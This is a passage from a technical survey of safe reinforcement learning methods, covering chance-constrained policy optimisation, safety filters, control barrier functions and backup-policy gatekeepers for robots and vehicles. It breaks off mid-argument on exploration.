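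"Constrained Policy Optimization" tested CPO on simulated robots that had to run in a circle without leaving a narrow zone, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO brought the cost close to the limit and kept it there. On a four-legged robot, a primal-dual method stayed roughly within the limit for about 350 updates. When the robot then learned to run, the cost rose sharply before the method could raise its penalty enough. Fixed penalties did worse. With a penalty of 1, the same robot incurred very high costs, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

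CPO did much worse on Ray and colleagues' benchmark. Even when it works as intended, it limits only the average cost, so a policy can satisfy the constraint even if rare episodes are very costly.

### The noise in counting violations

CPO can enforce a chance constraint if the designer redefines an episode's cost as 1 if its original cost exceeded L and 0 otherwise, and sets the new limit to η. The expected cost is then the violation probability. The disadvantage is that only episodes with violations carry any information.

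Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization*, analyse how noisy this makes each update. If a policy violates the limit with probability p, the fraction of violations in N episodes has variance p(1 − p)/N. Dividing by p² gives the relative variance:

(1 − p) / (pN)

If the algorithm uses N independent episodes to estimate the probability p that an episode violates the safety constraint, the squared relative standard error of the estimate is (1 − p)/(pN), or about 1/(pN) for small p. To estimate p with a standard error of 10% of its value, the algorithm needs 900 episodes if p is 10%, 4,900 if p is 2% and 99,900 if p is 0.1%.

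The update depends on the difference between p and η, which can be even harder to estimate than p. If p is 1% and η is 2%, an estimate of p from 100 episodes has a standard error of about one percentage point, as large as the difference itself. The gradient is also hard to estimate, because there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 episodes contains a violation. In that case, the estimated gradient is zero and the batch provides no information about which actions are dangerous.

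Limiting CVaR instead helps only a little. CVaR depends on the worst fraction η of episodes, whether or not any of them broke the limit, so a batch with no violations still produces a gradient. But at η = 0.02, only two episodes in 100 contribute. Tangri and Calliess show that the relative variance of the gradient is of order 1/(ηN), and that the same usually holds for the CVaR estimate. If costs have an upper bound, the CVaR estimate can become precise as η shrinks, but the gradient stays noisy.

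Their own method uses the mean and variance of cost, and every episode with a non-zero cost contributes to both. If a fraction f of episodes has a non-zero cost, the relative variance is of order 1/(fN), which does not grow as η shrinks. The table shows how many episodes contribute to each estimate when p is 1% and η is 2%.

| Quantity the algorithm estimates | Contributing episodes out of 1,000, if every episode has some cost | Contributing episodes out of 1,000, if 1.5% have some cost |
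|---|---|---|
| Violation probability | 10 | 10 |
| CVaR | 20 | 15 |
| Mean and variance | 1,000 | 15 |

The advantage is large for costs that accumulate in every episode, such as energy use, but disappears if the only cost is a rare collision.

The result also assumes that no small group of episodes dominates the variance. Suppose an episode's cost is normally 50, but a sudden fault raises it to 150 in 3% of episodes. A batch of 50 episodes has a 22% chance of containing no faults, in which case the sample variance is zero and the estimate misses the fault, even though it uses every episode. The mean and variance are most useful when dangerous episodes are extreme versions of ordinary ones, as when a robot that usually drains half its battery occasionally drains it all.

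### The Canary constraint

Tangri and Calliess call the September 2026 version of their algorithm Canary. It modifies CPO to enforce two conditions on the total cost of an episode, which has mean μ and standard deviation σ:

(1/η − 1) σ² ≤ (L − μ)² and μ ≤ L

Taking square roots gives the Cantelli margin, L − μ ≥ σ√(1/η − 1), so L must be at least 7σ above μ when η = 0.02. Canary's constraint is therefore a distributionally robust chance constraint whose ambiguity set contains every distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

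The second condition is necessary because squaring removes the sign of L − μ. With L = 100 and σ = 10, a policy with a mean cost of 170 satisfies the first condition even though at least 98% of its episodes exceed the limit.

Canary is robust to the shape of the cost distribution but not to errors in μ and σ, which it estimates from a batch and treats as exact. For 100 episodes with roughly Gaussian costs, typical errors are 7% in σ and 0.1σ in μ. If both estimates are too low by these amounts, an estimated margin of 7σ is actually 6.4σ, and the worst-case violation probability rises from 2% to 2.4%. The errors can be much larger for skewed costs or smaller batches.

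The constraint can also reject a policy because some of its episodes have unusually low costs. Suppose L is 100 and η is 0.02. A policy with a cost of 90 in every episode passes because its variance is zero. Another policy has a cost of 90 in half its episodes and 10 in the rest, so its cost never exceeds that of the first. Its mean is 50 and its standard deviation is 40, so it would need a margin of 280 and fails. An agent could satisfy the constraint by raising the cost of its low-cost episodes.

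### Learning the second moment

The variance depends on E[C²], and the square of an episode's cost is not a sum of separate step costs, which is what a value function learns to predict. Canary solves this by adding the cost so far, y, to the state. Without discounting,

C² = Σₜ (cₜ² + 2yₜcₜ)

Suppose three steps have costs of 3, 1 and 2. The cost so far is 0, 3 and 4 at the start of each step, so the terms are 9, 1 + 6 and 4 + 16, which add up to 36, the square of the total cost of 6. Each term depends only on the current step and the augmented state, so an ordinary value function can estimate the expected sum. With discounting, the state also includes the current discount factor.

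The extra variable also lets the policy's actions depend on how much of the limit has been used. A robot with a battery limit of 100 units should act differently after using 20 than after using 90, even if its position and speed are the same.

Canary then rearranges the first condition:

(1/η − 1) E[C²] + 2Lμ ≤ μ²/η + L²

Value functions can predict both terms on the left. The μ² on the right is the square of an average, so it can't be written as a sum of step costs within a single episode. Canary therefore predicts the new mean the same way CPO does, then squares it.

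### The recovery rule

A policy early in training may be so far from safe that no update within the trust region can satisfy both conditions. Canary therefore has three tiers:

1. If some update can meet both conditions, Canary chooses the one with the highest predicted reward among those that do.
2. If an update can bring the mean below L but none can meet the first condition, Canary ignores reward. It reduces the violation of that condition as far as possible while keeping the mean below L.
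3. If no update can bring the mean below L, Canary reduces the mean as far as possible.

Suppose L is 100 and η is 0.02. A policy with a mean of 130 and a standard deviation of 10 would typically start in the third tier. With a mean of 90, it would be in the second tier, because its mean must be at least 70 below L and is only 10 below. Once the mean falls to 30 or less, the policy can improve reward again.

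The first version of the algorithm, from January 2026, had no middle tier. If the mean was at or above L, that version switched to ordinary CPO with a limit on the mean.

### The worst-case bound and its gaps

Tangri and Calliess extend CPO's theorem to their constraint. After an update in the first tier,

(1/η − 1)σ² − (L − μ)² ≤ K [ (1/η − 1)A₂ + 2LA₁ + (2A₁/η)(μ_k + A₁/(1 − γ)) ]

The left side is positive when the new policy violates the first condition. K is √(2κ)γ/(1 − γ)², the same factor as in CPO's bound, with γ now the discount factor for costs. A₁ and A₂ are the largest expected advantages for cost and squared cost, and μ_k is the mean cost before the update. The theorem also shows that the new mean is at most L + KA₁.

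This bound limits how far an update can miss the constraint, but it does not usefully limit the probability of a violation. Even with κ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and A₁ as low as 0.01, the new mean could be 14 above L. Cantelli's inequality then gives no upper limit on the violation probability.

The theorem also assumes exact expectations and an exact solution to the update problem. Canary uses batch estimates, learned value functions and a linear approximation to the constraint, so a real update can violate the constraint by more than the theorem allows. Most importantly, the experiments do not discount costs (γ = 1), which makes the denominator of K zero and the bound infinite. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for the reported training runs. A version of the theorem for fixed-length episodes might avoid this problem.

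### Experiments with a 2% limit

The September version tests Canary with η = 0.02 on three simulated tasks, with 30 training runs, or *seeds*, for each. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot tries to run as fast as possible within a battery energy limit of 150. In PointGoal, a simple robot must reach goals while avoiding hazards, with a cost limit of 100. In IcyLake, an agent crosses a grid of deep snow and slippery ice, with a limit of 5.5.

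The comparison includes CPO with violations as its cost, a CVaR version (CVaR-CPO), and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm with no safety limit. Canary, CPO and CVaR-CPO use the same trust region and update procedure. They differ mainly in the constraint, although CVaR-CPO also needs an extra network to learn the distribution of costs.

On PointGoal, Canary was no more reliable than CVaR-CPO. Each kept to the 2% limit in 26 of 30 training runs (87%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 96%), so someone who trains a single robot still faces a substantial risk of an unreliable policy.

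A fourth baseline, CPPO, combines PPO with a CVaR constraint and an adjustable penalty. On IcyLake, Tangri and Calliess tried 12 settings, all of which led to violations in 32% to 37% of episodes. The reward was close to the maximum of 1, and CPPO behaved like PPO without a constraint. On EcoAnt, the best setting still produced violations at about twice the permitted rate, and stronger penalties sharply reduced the reward. CPPO was the only algorithm that Tangri and Calliess tuned by a search, so poorly chosen settings are unlikely to explain its failure.

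These measurements cover only the second half of training, so they can miss most of the harm. An agent that breaks the limit in half of its first 1,000 episodes and in 1% of the next 9,000 would count as reliable at η = 0.02, even though the measurements would exclude 540 of its 590 violations.

### The price of the margin

A 7σ margin can reduce performance. If the EcoAnt robot's energy use had a standard deviation of 10, the robot would have to keep nearly half its battery in reserve. It would then run more slowly, because running faster takes more energy.

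A Gaussian margin would be much smaller, but Tangri and Calliess warn that Gaussian tails understate the risk. The tile costs in the January version of IcyLake illustrate the problem. An ice tile costs 0.5, plus 10 if the agent slips, which happens 10% of the time. A snow tile always costs 2. Crossing six ice tiles costs 9 on average and crossing six snow tiles costs 12, so an algorithm that minimises expected cost chooses the ice.

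The cost of the six ice tiles has a standard deviation of 7.3. If the limit were 22, two slips would be enough to exceed it, and the probability of at least two slips is 11.4%. A Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation would exceed the limit with probability 3.8%, which wrongly satisfies a 5% chance constraint. Cantelli's inequality gives an upper bound of 24%, which is cautious but correct. The snow path has no variance and passes both the Gaussian and Cantelli tests. In the January experiments, with a limit of 15 and η = 0.05, only Tangri and Calliess's algorithm switched entirely to snow, which raised its average cost.

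In the September experiments, Canary often fell short of its target safety margin. On EcoAnt and PointGoal, its policies satisfied the chance constraint but violated the moment constraint. If the mean cost is 3σ below the limit, the violation probability can be as high as 10% for an unfavourable cost distribution, but it is only 0.13% for a Gaussian. The observed safety on these two tasks therefore depended on cost distributions that were milder than the worst case. Pushing the policy towards the moment constraint seems to have been useful, but the results do not show that Canary can enforce a distributionally robust guarantee.

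The January version made a stronger claim of "zero constraint violations during training in feasible environments", based on five seeds per experiment. In its EcoAnt experiment, η was 0.1 and the robot had a battery of 500 units, large enough for the agent to start within the safe region. The September version uses a stricter η and six times as many seeds, but it claims only that violations are rare in the second half of training.

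### Other ways to learn under a chance constraint

Several other methods change the gradient or the form of the policy. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, give two explicit formulas for the gradient of the probability that the agent stays in a safe set. The second has lower variance, and either can be used with a range of policy-gradient algorithms. They also show theoretically that constraining this probability gives a better trade-off between reward and safety than constraining cumulative cost. This theory applies to the learned policy and does not limit violations in the training episodes.

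A policy with a chance constraint may earn more reward by choosing between actions at random. Suppose one action earns 10 with a 4% risk of violation and another earns 4 with no risk. If the allowed risk is η = 0.02, an agent that must always choose the same action can earn only 4, but one that tosses a fair coin to choose earns 7 on average with a 2% risk. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that an optimal policy of this form always exists, with two actions and a biased coin that depend on the state.

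The constraint requires the agent to remain safe for the next T steps with probability at least 1 − η. For training, the method replaces this constraint with a stricter limit on expected cumulative cost and adapts CPO to learn two actions and the coin that chooses between them. Adding the coin improved existing algorithms' performance on Safety Gym tasks under the same safety limits. The method aims to make the learned policy safe in operation but does not guarantee safety during training.

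SafeMPO (Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler, 2026) makes the policy gradually safer instead of forcing it into the safe set at once. In each round, the algorithm finds an improved action distribution that is closer to meeting the constraints, then trains a neural network to copy it. Mattick and colleagues prove that this process converges to the safe set and report more stable learning early in training, when the agent has little information about where the limits lie. Early policies can still be unsafe because the proof only guarantees where training ends.

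*SB-TRPO* (Kanwar, Wagner and Ong, 2025) addresses tasks that allow no cost at all. Each update must achieve at least a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction available within the trust region, and the rest of the step can improve reward. If the best possible update would reduce cost by 10 and the fraction is 0.6, the chosen update must reduce it by at least 6. This controls the rate of progress towards safety but does not limit the number of violations during training.

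A stronger aim is a safe policy at whatever moment training stops. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) pursues this with policy updates adapted from a constrained optimisation method. Such a guarantee covers the intermediate policies as well as the final one, so it is more relevant to training on a real machine. But the algorithm relies on estimated value functions, so poor estimates can still lead to an unsafe policy.

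### Bellman distributional certificates

In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, Lu and Yi (2026) calculate the violation probability directly instead of using moments. They treat the cost limit as a budget and build a table of the probability that it will run out, given the state, remaining budget and time. To be conservative, they round the initial budget down and each step's cost up. With a grid spacing of 0.1, for example, they count a cost of 0.42 as 0.5.

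The table is filled in backwards from the end of the episode. Each entry is the worst-case average of the entries for the possible next states, over an ambiguity set of transition probabilities. This set uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but with the observed and candidate distributions in the opposite order from the balls described earlier. The reversal allows an outcome that has never occurred in the data to have positive probability, which the earlier balls ruled out. With at most three possible next states per action, 300 state-action pairs and 95% confidence, an outcome that never occurs in 100 trials of an action can still have a probability of up to 16% in the ambiguity set. If it still hasn't occurred after 5,000 trials, the maximum is 0.5%.

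The same ambiguity sets work for every policy, including one that the algorithm chooses after looking at the data, so the algorithm avoids the optimizer's curse without a separate safety test for each candidate. With enough samples, it returns a policy that satisfies the chance constraint and earns nearly as much reward as the best policy that satisfies the constraint with a small safety margin. The proof assumes a limited number of possible next states and a planner that can solve the resulting optimization problem, which may be hard.

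Lu and Yi tested the method on a simulated power grid with a battery, where the agent had to keep the probability of excessive line overloads below 15%. With 1,500 samples of each action in each state, the method returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials. With 5,000, it found the best policy every time. An alternative that limited expected cost returned no policy with 10,000 samples or fewer. With a million, its reward was still about 0.2% lower.

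A second algorithm uses policy gradients and does not need a transition model. It tests the trained policy on fresh episodes and returns "UNRESOLVED" if it cannot confirm that the policy is safe. This test takes about 74,000 episodes to certify one constraint with a margin of one percentage point and 95% confidence.

Both guarantees cover only a policy that the algorithm returns or accepts. The first algorithm assumes a *generative model*, a simulator that can start from any state and try any action. It samples every action, including the dangerous ones, equally often in every state. On a real power grid, collecting the 5,000 samples with which it found the best policy would mean taking each dangerous action 5,000 times in every state.

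## Filters that replace unsafe actions during training

An agent learning on a real machine cannot safely try every action. A *safety filter* checks each action the agent proposes before the machine executes it, and either lets it through or substitutes a safer one. The agent then learns from the result. Because safety depends on the filter, the agent can use any learning algorithm, and its early policies can propose unsafe actions.

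If a robot is one metre from a wall and the agent proposes driving towards it at 3 metres per second, some filters hand control to a backup policy, such as an emergency stop. Others make the smallest change that removes the danger, for example by cutting the speed to half a metre per second. Either way, the agent receives the reward and next state that the replacement action produces.

### The filtering theorem

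*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter does not limit how well an agent can eventually perform, contrary to what many researchers have assumed.

Let Ω be the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever with certainty. An action in one of these states is safe if every possible next state also lies in Ω. A filter φ turns a proposed action a in state s into the action φ(s, a), and it is perfect if two conditions hold everywhere in Ω:

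1. φ(s, a) is always a safe action.
2. φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe.

The theorem assumes that every training episode starts in Ω, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time. It makes three claims:

- The agent stays in Ω throughout training, whatever it proposes.
- A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes also converges behind the filter.
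- The best policy behind the filter earns as much as the best policy that never fails, provided the filter stays in place.

The safety claim follows directly from the definition, since each filtered action leads to another state in Ω. Convergence carries over because the environment and the filter together form another Markov decision process with fixed probabilities. For the claim about reward, compare the Bellman equation for the best policy behind the filter with the one for the best safe policy:

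V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] }

V(s) = max over safe a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }

The values of φ(s, a) over all actions a are exactly the safe actions, so the two equations are the same. A discounted Bellman equation has only one solution, so both equations give the same value function.

For example, suppose braking is worth 5 in total future reward, coasting is worth 8, and accelerating is worth 12 but is unsafe. If a perfect filter replaces accelerating with braking, choosing to accelerate also yields 5, so the agent learns to coast, which is the best safe choice.

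### How much depends on a perfect filter

If the filter in this example also blocked coasting, the agent could earn a reward of only 5 and could not discover that coasting earns more. If the filter sometimes let the agent accelerate, the agent could learn to accelerate, because that earns the highest reward. A gap in the filter can therefore matter more for a learning agent than for a fixed controller, which does not learn to exploit it.

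The definition of a safe action also rules out many realistic systems, including those that chance constraints are meant for. If wind gusts follow a Gaussian distribution, every action a drone takes has a tiny chance of causing a crash. No state then guarantees safety forever, so Ω is empty and the theorem does not apply.

Even when a perfect filter exists, it is hard to compute. According to Oh and colleagues, the exact method does not scale beyond six continuous state variables, whereas their simulated car had 40 sensor readings in one task and 72 in the other. They therefore trained a neural network to estimate how safe each state is, along with a fallback policy that tries to avoid failure, and built two filters from them:

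- The value-based filter relies on the network's estimate.
- The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy. It accepts the action only if the car comes to a stop, because a stopped car stays safe.

The rollout-based filter meets the first condition for a perfect filter if its simulation is accurate. It may not meet the second, because it rejects a safe action whenever the fallback policy cannot recover from it.

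In one task the car drove to a goal among pillars, and in the other it circled quickly inside a square of walls. With the rollout-based filter, the car committed no violations in five training runs on each task. The value-based filter allowed some violations, but fewer than CPO or a standard learner with no filter. Both filters led to final rewards at least as high as those of the other methods. On the circling task, the rollout-based filter also sped up learning, probably because the car spent less time hitting walls.

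These counts cover only the last stage of the work. Training the fallback policy took two million simulated steps, compared with 100,000 and 150,000 for the two tasks. Oh and colleagues also set the value-based filter's threshold by trying several settings and keeping the one that gave the best results. Without a simulator, any violations in these preparatory stages would happen on the real machine.

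### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary, gives a filter a quick way to test an action. The action passes if

dh/dt ≥ −βh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under that action and β is a positive constant. If this condition holds at all times, h never falls below its starting value multiplied by e^(−βt). The system can approach the boundary but never cross it. If h is a robot's distance from a wall and β is 0.5 per second, the robot may approach at 5 metres per second from 10 metres away, but only at 1 metre per second from 2 metres.

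When an action fails the test, the filter looks for the closest action that passes. For a robot that controls its own velocity v, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use a formula:

v_safe = v + (−βh − n·v) n / ‖n‖²

Here n is the gradient of h, which points away from the danger. Suppose the robot is 2 metres from a wall to its east and proposes moving east at 3 metres per second and north at 1. The filter cuts the eastward speed to 1 and leaves the northward speed unchanged. Because a computer acts only at discrete time steps, the guarantee has a small error. Yang and colleagues prove that this error shrinks to zero as the time step does.

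### The worst-case barrier condition

The test above works only if the filter can predict how h will change. Long, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Safe and Stable Control Synthesis for Uncertain System Models*, allow the dynamics to depend on unknown quantities ξ, for which the designer has only a sample of past values. Their condition is

inf { P(dh/dt + βh ≥ 0) : P in 𝒫 } ≥ 1 − η

where 𝒫 is a Wasserstein ball around the sample. They replace this condition with a stricter one on worst-case CVaR, which produces a convex problem that a controller can solve at each step.

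Suppose a robot 10 metres from a wall chooses a speed v, but its motors produce a speed of v(1 + ξ). Every recorded value of ξ is zero, so the ordinary condition allows speeds up to 5 metres per second. Moving the distribution of ξ by up to r can raise its CVaR by r/η, so the robust condition is

v(1 + r/η) ≤ 5

With η = 0.02, a radius of 0.002 allows 4.5 metres per second and a radius of 0.02 allows only 2.5. The margin is proportional to v because the same percentage error does more harm at high speed.

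In a simulated cruise-control task, Long and colleagues' controller stayed safe when the assumed error bounds or error distribution were wrong, while an ordinary barrier filter, a filter with fixed error bounds and a chance-constrained filter did not.

A large ambiguity ball can leave the filter with no acceptable action. *Feasibility Analysis and Regularity Characterization of Distributionally Robust Safe Stabilizing Controllers* (Mestres, Long and colleagues, 2023) gives one necessary and two sufficient conditions for an acceptable action to exist. Checking these conditions is much faster than running the solver.

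Chriat and Sun (2023), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control Barrier Function using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, object that Long and colleagues limit the risk of breaking the barrier condition when they should limit the risk of breaking the safety constraint itself. They instead compute the worst-case CVaR of the safety constraint for each state, then apply the barrier condition to that value. This requires differentiating the solution to an optimisation problem, which they do with software for differentiable convex programming.

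Their experiments test only a simplified case of the method. They assume that the noise is added to the constraint, so it shifts the CVaR by the same amount in every state, which is equivalent to enlarging the obstacle. Both simulations also simplify the calculation by setting the margin to the largest noise value in the sample, so the ambiguity radius has no effect. The simulated car and small aircraft stayed further from obstacles than with an ordinary barrier filter. Both followed fixed controllers, and the study doesn't report failure rates.

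Long and colleagues' condition limits the risk at each moment rather than over a whole trajectory. *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications* (2025) uses a barrier certificate to give a lower bound on the probability of staying safe throughout the trajectory. The certificate is easiest to compute when the dynamics are polynomials.

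### Searching for the last safe moment to switch

Barrier functions are difficult to design for complicated machines. Cherenson, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties*, use a backup policy instead. Their filter, DRS-gatekeeper, lets a high-performance *nominal policy* run for as long as the backup policy could still rescue the system. It therefore has to search only for a switching time, not for a whole sequence of actions. At each step it does the following:

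1. It considers M candidate switching times, starting with the present.
2. For each candidate, it simulates N runs with randomly drawn disturbances. The nominal policy acts until the switching time and the backup policy acts afterwards.
3. It records the smallest safety margin H in each run. This includes the margin at the end of the run, when the system must have reached a set of states where the backup policy can keep it safe.
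4. It counts a run as a failure if H is at or below a threshold slightly above zero.
5. It converts the number of failures into an upper confidence bound on the failure probability.
6. It selects the latest switching time whose bound is low enough. If none qualifies, it keeps the switching time from the previous step.

While the system is well away from danger, the filter keeps postponing the switching time, so the backup policy never acts. If the filter repeatedly fails to find a new switching time, the old one arrives and the backup policy takes over. The filter keeps running the same test and returns control to the nominal policy when a later switching time qualifies.

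### The inflated threshold

The simulated disturbances come from a nominal distribution, which may be wrong. Cherenson and colleagues assume that the true distribution lies within a radius r of it. They measure distance by the furthest that any of the probability has to move, rather than by the average, as in the Wasserstein balls described so far.

Let K be the most that H can change per unit change in the disturbance. The proof that a higher failure threshold covers the whole ambiguity set takes three steps:

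1. Because the true distribution is within r of the nominal one, it is possible to pair every true disturbance w with a nominal disturbance w′ at most r away.
2. If w causes a failure, then H(w) < 0, and so H(w′) ≤ H(w) + Kr ≤ Kr.
3. Every true failure is therefore paired with a nominal run whose margin is at most Kr, which gives

P(H < 0) ≤ P̂(H ≤ Kr)

where P is the true distribution and P̂ the nominal one. The filter never has to search for the worst distribution. It only has to treat narrow escapes as failures. In the racing-car experiment below, K was 2 and r was 0.25, so a run counted as a failure if the car came within half a metre of the edge of the track.

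This distance avoids the large r/η margin that ordinary Wasserstein balls require. Suppose the nominal disturbance is always zero and r is 0.1. An ordinary ball includes a distribution in which 2% of disturbances have size 5, while the ball used here includes only distributions whose disturbances never exceed 0.1. This is a stronger assumption, because a gust that exceeds the radius even once in a million steps puts the true distribution outside the ball, and no realistic sample could rule out such a gust. Cherenson and colleagues suggest treating r as a tuning parameter when it is unknown.

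### The confidence bound

If k of the N simulated runs fail, the filter uses the largest failure probability q at which k or fewer failures would still occur with probability at least ρ. Since the filter picks the best of M candidates, it needs a stricter test for each one to avoid the optimizer's curse. It sets

ρ = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/M)

With δ = 0.1 and 50 candidates, ρ is about 0.2%.

The backup policy may also fail later, with probability up to p_b. To keep the overall probability of failure below η, the bound on q must be at most (η − p_b)/(1 − p_b). With η = 0.1 and p_b = 0.05, this limit is 5.3%. A little over 30 failures in 1,000 runs would be acceptable.

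In one test, Cherenson and colleagues set η = 0.01, δ = 0.01 and p_b = 0.005, with 50 candidate switching times and 1,000 runs for each. By the same arithmetic, the bound on q is 0.85% even with no failures in 1,000 runs. This is above the 0.5% allowed, so the filter could never approve a switching time. The backup policy controlled the vehicle 100% of the time, and the vehicle never reached its goal. The filter would have needed at least 1,690 runs per candidate.

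### Results for DRS-gatekeeper

The main comparison used a simulated vehicle that had to reach a goal past two obstacles and could not slow below 9 metres per second. DRS-gatekeeper kept it safe from 24 of 25 random starting points, or 96%. The four other methods managed between 4% and 28%:

- A predictive controller based on a Wasserstein ball achieved 28%.
- A distributionally robust barrier filter achieved 16%.
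- The original gatekeeper, which simulates a single run without random disturbances, also achieved 16%.
- A filter that considers switching only after one step achieved 4%.

The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the comparison favours DRS-gatekeeper in some ways. A run counted as unsafe if the predictive controller or the barrier filter found no acceptable action, even without a collision. The predictive controller also had to use a linear approximation of the vehicle. The predictive controller took 7.3 seconds per decision, while DRS-gatekeeper took 0.02 seconds, which is less than the 0.05-second time step.

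The other two experiments compared a nominal policy with and without the filter. The racing car had to complete half a lap of the Barcelona circuit, and an F-16 fighter jet had to fly low and fast through a canyon. Each figure comes from 50 simulated runs.

| Test | Safe without filter | Safe with filter | Average speed without filter | Average speed with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car, Gaussian errors | 92% | 94% | 52.2 m/s | 52.1 m/s |
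| Racing car, errors from recorded laps | 76% | 92% | 52.5 m/s | 51.6 m/s |
| F-16 | 40% | 88% | 200 m/s | 194 m/s |

The improvement for the F-16 is clear. For the racing car with recorded errors, chance alone would produce a difference as large as that between 76% and 92% about 5% of the time.

The formal guarantee does not cover the car or the jet, because Cherenson and colleagues designed both backup policies by hand and did not verify them. They also set K by hand. Without a verified backup policy, the method can at most guarantee safety over the simulated horizon, which was half a second for the car and 3.3 seconds for the jet. The jet failed in 12% of flights, although η was 5%. This failure rate would be possible even under a valid guarantee, because η applies to each approval and the risk accumulates over a flight.

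All the nominal policies were fixed, so these experiments did not test the filter on an agent that was still learning. In principle, the filter could simulate the agent's current policy, since it starts afresh at every step. However, its disturbance samples come from past driving or flying, and a learning agent may try a manoeuvre that nobody has recorded. The model's errors may then be larger than r allows.

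### Filters that learn alongside the agent

In *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2022) used a probabilistic filter during training. Their agent learns a model of its environment, and a neural network predicts the worst future violation after each action. The prediction is a Gaussian distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, where positive values mean the agent will break the limit. If m + zσ is above zero, a second policy, trained only for safety, chooses the action instead.

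They set z to 2 in two tasks and to 1 in the other two. If the prediction is Gaussian, an action that barely passes the filter has a 2.3% chance of leading to a violation when z is 2, and a 16% chance when z is 1. For an arbitrary distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, Cantelli's bound allows up to 20% and 50%, so the filter is not distributionally robust. It still had the fewest training violations of the eight algorithms in all four simulated tasks.

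In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) train the filter entirely inside a learned model. Several neural networks predict the next state, and the method treats the model as unreliable wherever their predictions differ too much. The filter learns to avoid both failures and unreliable regions. As the agent collects more data, the reliable region grows and the next version of the filter can permit more actions.

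In each state, the filter draws a boundary through the set of possible actions and accepts only those on one side. If actions run from −1 to 1, for example, it might accept everything above −0.8 in a harmless state but only actions above 0.5 in a dangerous one. A small penalty for restrictive boundaries discourages unnecessary rejections. Without it, the filter still worked but the agent earned less reward.

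In ten runs on a task where a cart balances a pole, the method had at most one failure per run. On that task and on a simulated walking robot, it cut failures at least a hundredfold compared with three other methods. These counts exclude any failures during the collection of the initial data set, which Eisele and colleagues gathered with separate controllers.

An unfiltered learner earned more reward on both tasks. This is consistent with the filtering theorem, which compares a perfect filter only with the best safe policy. On the walking robot, the filtered agent's reward also stopped improving early. Eisele and colleagues suggest that the reliable region grows too slowly when there are many state variables. Their filter has no formal guarantee for the real environment because it can be only as accurate as the model.

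### How replacing actions distorts learning

When a filter replaces an action, the agent observes the outcome of an action it did not choose. Suppose the agent proposes accelerating towards a wall and the filter brakes instead. If the agent records the outcome under "accelerate", it wrongly learns that accelerating near a wall is as good as braking. Recording the outcome under "brake" gives a correct estimate for braking, but the agent learns nothing about accelerating.

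Recording the replacement action also causes an error in policy-gradient methods, whose formula is correct only if the policy chose the recorded actions. If the policy would brake 10% of the time but the filter makes it brake every time, braking gets ten times its proper weight in the update.

Oh and colleagues record the action the agent proposes and treat the filter as part of the environment. This makes the learning problem consistent, as the theorem requires, but the agent gains nothing by proposing braking itself rather than an action that the filter will replace with braking. Its policy may therefore be safe only when the filter is in place.

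A policy trained without a filter may keep proposing the same unsafe action after one is added, so the machine switches back and forth between the policy's choices and the filter's. An agent that trains with the filter can learn to avoid this switching if the switching reduces its reward.

### Removing the filter after training

Removing a filter saves computing time at every step. Removing a barrier filter also avoids the need for accurate estimates of the machine's position, which are hard to obtain on a walking robot. To test what happens without the filter, Yang and colleagues trained a simulated robot to cross a field of obstacles, using a barrier filter, a penalty for proposing unsafe actions, both or neither. The penalty is zero when the filter leaves an action unchanged and grows with the size of the correction. They then tested each policy in 1,000 random layouts.

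| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor penalty | Not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When tested without the filter, the policy that had trained with only the filter did worse than the policy that had never had one. The filter had prevented all collisions during training, so the policy could not learn from them as the unfiltered policy had.

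Like the penalty in Pfrommer and colleagues' method, this one encourages the agent to propose the safe action itself. Most of the safety that remained without the filter seems to have come from the penalty, since the difference between 92.7% and 91.9% is within sampling error. The filter mainly helped during training, by preventing violations and speeding up learning. It may also have made the policy more robust. When tested without the filter and with random disturbances added to the robot's motion, the policy trained with both the filter and the penalty succeeded in 91.7% of layouts, compared with 87.6% for the policy trained with the penalty alone.

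Yang and colleagues also trained a humanoid robot in simulation with both the filter and the penalty, then ran it in the real world without the filter. It walked around obstacles even when its commands would have led to a collision. It also climbed steps 30 centimetres high, where a policy trained with neither the filter nor the penalty stumbled. These were demonstrations, so they do not give a failure rate.

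Removing the filter in the obstacle test raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%, even with the penalty. Oh and colleagues recommend keeping the same filter after training, since their theorem covers only the policy and the filter together. A designer who removes the filter has a new controller, which needs its own safety test. A policy that fails 7.3% of the time would have about a 1 in 80,000 chance of passing the 149-episode test for a 2% limit.

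## What safe exploration requires

Filters, planners and constrained updates can keep a learning agent safe only if something rules out dangerous possibilities before the agent encounters them. Data alone cannot rule them out, and the proof is short.

### Why prior knowledge is unavoidable

Suppose an agent has several familiar actions and one action, b, that it has never tried. Two possible environments are identical except that b earns the highest reward in the first and destroys the machine in the second. The agent must keep the probability of a violation over its whole training run at or below η in either environment.

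1. Until the agent tries b, its observations have the same probabilities in both environments.
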